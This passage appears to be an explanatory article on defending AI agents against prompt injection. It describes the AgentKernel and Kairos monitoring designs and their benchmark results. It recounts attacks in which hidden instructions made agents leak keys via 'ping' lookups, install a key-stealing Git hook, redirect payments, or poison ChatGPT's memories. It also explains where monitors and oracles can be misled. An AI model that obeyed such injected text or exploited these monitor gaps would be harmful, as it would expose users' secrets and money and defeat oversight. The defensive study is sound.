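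A check can also fail when nobody has tampered with it. Claude Code required the user's approval for many shell commands that could send data to unknown hosts, but not for `ping`. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an attack that used this exception. An instruction hidden in a code file made the agent read secrets such as access keys and send them out with `ping`. Before `ping` contacts a host, it looks up the host's name, and this lookup carried the secrets to the attacker's server. The harness held the whole conversation but still let the command run without approval. A network rule outside the harness that allowed lookups only for listed names could have stopped the leak.

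Language models that review actions, as in PolicyGuard and Claude Code's Auto Mode, make mistakes too. An outside layer can keep an agent from bypassing such a reviewer, but it can't make the reviewer more accurate.

### AgentKernel's allowlist for each tool call

AgentKernel is a design that connects a review of the agent's context to enforcement in the operating system. All access to the model, tools and stored memory goes through three interfaces, called adapters. A tool call then goes through these steps:

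1. Fixed rules compare the call with the permissions set by the developer, the operator and the current context. Only what all three permit is allowed.
2. If the rules can't settle the matter, a language model judges whether the action fits the user's stated goal. It may ask a person to confirm.
3. A privileged program turns the decision into a list of permitted file paths, network addresses and name lookups. It loads this list into the kernel through eBPF before the tool starts.
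4. The list applies to the tool and to every program the tool starts. If a process violates it, the privileged program pauses that process.
5. Afterwards, another component compares the recorded actions with the agent's plan. This can reveal actions that the model claims to have taken but didn't.

Zou and colleagues call the resulting guarantee semantic–syscall closure. In slightly shortened notation:

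```
syscalls(t) ⊆ Allow(t) = SemanticEval(t, S_max, M_t, taint)
```

Here `t` is a tool call, `S_max` is the widest set of permissions the agent can have, `M_t` is what the tool declares it needs, and `taint` stands for the trust labels on the data involved. The formula means that neither the tool nor any program it starts can make a system call outside the allowed set, however the tool is written. For example, if the script in the tampered skill were allowed to use one folder but not the network, the kernel would block it from uploading the login key.

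The guarantee is weaker for payments. A payment tool needs a connection to the bank whether it is paying the invoice or carrying out the letter's instructions, so the allowlist would contain the same address in both cases. A malicious payment tool could also use the permitted connection to pay a different account, and the kernel couldn't read the account number in the encrypted request. If the tool runs on a remote server, the local kernel doesn't control its processes.

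Closure also requires that the adapters be the only route to the model, tools and memory, and that the operating system's kernel be sound. Zou and colleagues say AgentKernel can run as a library embedded in the agent's application, as long as the agent has no other credentials or connections. But code in that application could tamper with an embedded library, as it could with Microsoft's toolkit, unless the parts that make decisions and hold keys run elsewhere.

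The decision can be wrong. Two of AgentKernel's checks use language models, and Zou and colleagues count both as components the system has to trust. The trust labels can be wrong too. AgentKernel labels each item in memory by working out which parts of a conversation support it, and an attacker could write text that blurs the boundary between trusted and untrusted parts. Zou and colleagues point to the kernel's allowlist as a backstop but acknowledge that wrong labels can make it too permissive. In that case, the allowlist limits the tool only to what the agent's maximum permissions and the tool's declaration allow.

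AgentKernel shows how the two layers could fit together, but Zou and colleagues report no experiments. They haven't measured how much the kernel checks slow tools down or how the system performs under attack, and their arguments for its guarantees haven't been machine-checked.

### Why holding an action enforces more policies

AgentKernel has to decide before the tool runs. Schneider's limits on enforcement apply to monitors that can only allow each step or stop the program. In *Edit Automata*, Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003) studied monitors that can also suppress an action without stopping the program and insert actions of their own. They call a monitor with all these powers an edit automaton. *More Enforceable Security Policies* shows that monitors with these extra powers can enforce every policy that Schneider's monitors can, and more.

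Ray's policy that a confirmation must eventually follow every payment shows the difference. An edit automaton can suppress the payment when the agent requests it and insert it later:

| Event | Actions released | Actions still held |
|---|---|---|
| The agent requests a payment. | None | The payment |
| The agent saves a note. | The note | The payment |
| The confirmation arrives. | The payment, followed by the confirmation | None |

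If the session ends before the confirmation arrives, the monitor discards the payment. No unconfirmed payment reaches the bank, and confirmed payments still go through.

Holding the payment changes the order of events, since the agent now saves the note before the bank receives the payment. The agent must also continue without the bank's reply. If the user won't confirm until the agent provides the bank's receipt, neither the payment nor the confirmation can go ahead.

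Holding an action gives a monitor more time to receive information from the sources it already has, but doesn't give it new ones. Two histories that look the same to the monitor when the agent requests an action may look different by the time the monitor has to release it, and waiting helps only if they do.

### How Kairos holds an agent's actions

*Kairos* applies this idea to coding agents. The agent and its harness run together in a small virtual machine, and a monitor on the host handles everything that passes through its shared files, network connection and terminal. Here is an attack that it is designed to stop:

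1. The user asks the agent to set up a software project. A guide written by an attacker tells the agent to install a pre-commit hook, a script that Git runs whenever someone is about to save a set of changes.
2. Many projects have legitimate hooks, so the policy can't decide whether to allow this one. The monitor puts the new file in a temporary layer that only the agent can see, and the agent continues.
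3. The agent saves some changes. The hook runs and tries to send the user's private key to an outside server, but the policy refuses the request.
4. A second language model or a person, called the oracle, reviews the hook together with this evidence and rejects it. The monitor discards the file before it reaches the user's real folder.

A monitor that had to decide at step 2 would have had to judge the hook before it ran.

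The policy releases an action immediately if the values that control it, such as a recipient or destination, come from trusted sources and the destination is allowed to receive the data. It refuses anything that an operator's rule forbids and holds the rest for the oracle. The oracle can release a held action but can't overrule a refusal.

Kairos can hold a network request by sending the agent a stand-in reply, as long as the agent doesn't need the real one. Some actions can't wait:

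- If the agent needs the reply, as when it fetches a web page, the oracle has to decide before the request leaves. Such a request can leak a secret by including it in the web address.
- Kairos doesn't hold the agent's messages to the user. Harm caused by the text of a reply is outside its scope.
- The prototype can keep only one group of held actions open at a time. If another action needs holding, the oracle has to decide on the current group first.

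Kairos can discard a file but can't remove it from the agent's conversation, so it has to notify the agent of each refusal. Otherwise, the agent might continue as if the action had succeeded.

### Results for Kairos

The researchers tested Kairos on three prompt injection benchmarks. AgentDyn extends AgentDojo with open-ended tasks in which the agent has to revise its plan as it learns more. In AutoDojo, the attacker uses a language model to rewrite each injection over six rounds. The oracle was GPT-4.1.

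| Benchmark and agent's model | Successful attacks: no defence | Kairos | Tasks completed without attacks: no defence | Kairos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4.1 | 47.0% | 2.7% | 82.7% | 85.1% |
| AgentDyn, GPT-4o | 37.8% | 1.7% | 53.3% | 51.7% |
| AutoDojo, GPT-4o mini | 52.4% | 8.8% | 66.7% | 65.3% |

In the researchers' own run of AgentDojo, Progent allowed 11.5 percent of attacks to succeed and completed 78.2 percent of tasks when there were no attacks. CaMeL allowed 0.2 percent of attacks to succeed but completed 38.0 percent of tasks. On AutoDojo, Progent's published attack success rate of 7.7 percent was slightly lower than Kairos's.

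Holding actions reduced the number of open-ended tasks the agent completed. When AgentDyn included attacks, the agent completed 37.1 percent of the user's tasks with Kairos, compared with 55.5 percent without a defence. Tasks that continued past one held action succeeded at 90 percent of their usual rate, but those that continued past two or more succeeded at 62 percent of that rate.

A strict version of the system, also tested on AgentDojo, refused everything the policy couldn't approve. Attacks succeeded about as rarely as with the full system, but when there were no attacks, the agent completed only 42.7 percent of tasks, half the full system's rate. The policy therefore provided most of the protection, while holding actions and consulting the oracle let the agent complete more tasks. The test removed both features together, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

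These tests also differ greatly from the system described above, because the benchmarks simulate their tools and so had no virtual machine boundary to monitor. Instead, an adapter gave Kairos each tool's name and arguments. In real use, Kairos would receive file operations and network requests, and operators could express fewer rules in those terms. The results are good evidence for the policy and the oracle, but none of the benchmarks contains an attack built from steps that each look legitimate, which is the kind of attack that makes holding most useful.

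When measured separately, the monitoring equipment added about 1.9 milliseconds to each file operation and 1.2 milliseconds to each network request. In AgentDojo runs without attacks, the oracle increased the number of tokens (the units of text that models process) by 17.7 percent.

### Whether the context behind a decision is true

Kairos guarantees that no action takes effect outside the virtual machine until the monitor releases it. This holds even if the agent is completely hostile, provided that the host, the monitor and the virtual machine's isolation are sound and the agent has no other way out. Kairos does not guarantee that the monitor will release only what the user wanted. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* likewise notes that enforcing a policy doesn't show that the policy captures the user's intentions.

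Kairos gets one important part of the context, the user's task, without relying on the harness. The task passes through the terminal connection on its way into the virtual machine, so the monitor receives it before the harness does. A compromised harness can't replace the task with an invented one, and compaction can't rewrite the monitor's copy. This serves a similar purpose to authenticating the user's messages but doesn't require trusted code inside the harness. The prototype takes the task from the command that starts the agent, so in a longer conversation the monitor would have to capture each new message in the same way.

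The monitor also has to work out where values came from, which it does by comparing text. For the three payments, this would probably work as follows if the user's task is the only trusted source:

- The typed account appears in the task, so the policy releases the payment.
- The account on the invoice doesn't appear in the task, so the policy holds the payment. The oracle can compare the invoice with the user's request to pay it and release the payment.
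- The account in the letter doesn't appear in the task either. The oracle can see that the user asked only for a spending summary and refuse the payment.

But suppose the operator has also marked the bank's list of past payees as trusted, and the agent has read that list. The printer is a genuine supplier, so the account in the letter matches a trusted value. The policy would then release the payment without consulting the oracle, because Kairos can't distinguish an attacker's copy of an account number from an identical trusted one.

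The invoice might also contain an unauthorized demand for a second payment. The oracle has to read the invoice to determine what the user delegated, so that text can mislead it. The AutoDojo attacks that still succeeded involved similar tasks, where the user had told the agent to follow a document and the oracle treated the document's instructions as the user's own.

Context can also be false before a session begins. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an attack on ChatGPT's macOS app in which a malicious document or website wrote instructions into the app's "Memories" feature. The app then sent the user's later conversations to the attacker. If a reviewer treated those memories as the user's wishes, it could approve the transfer, and an outer layer would enforce that approval. Kairos tries to prevent this by giving each file the agent writes a label based on everything the agent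 had read beforehand, so an untrusted instruction doesn't become trusted when the agent saves it. The labelling works only if the saved memories pass through the monitor.

An operator can limit the harm from a deceived oracle by adding rules that the oracle can't overrule, such as a maximum daily payment. The Kairos tests left out such rules so that the results wouldn't depend on rules written with known attacks in mind.
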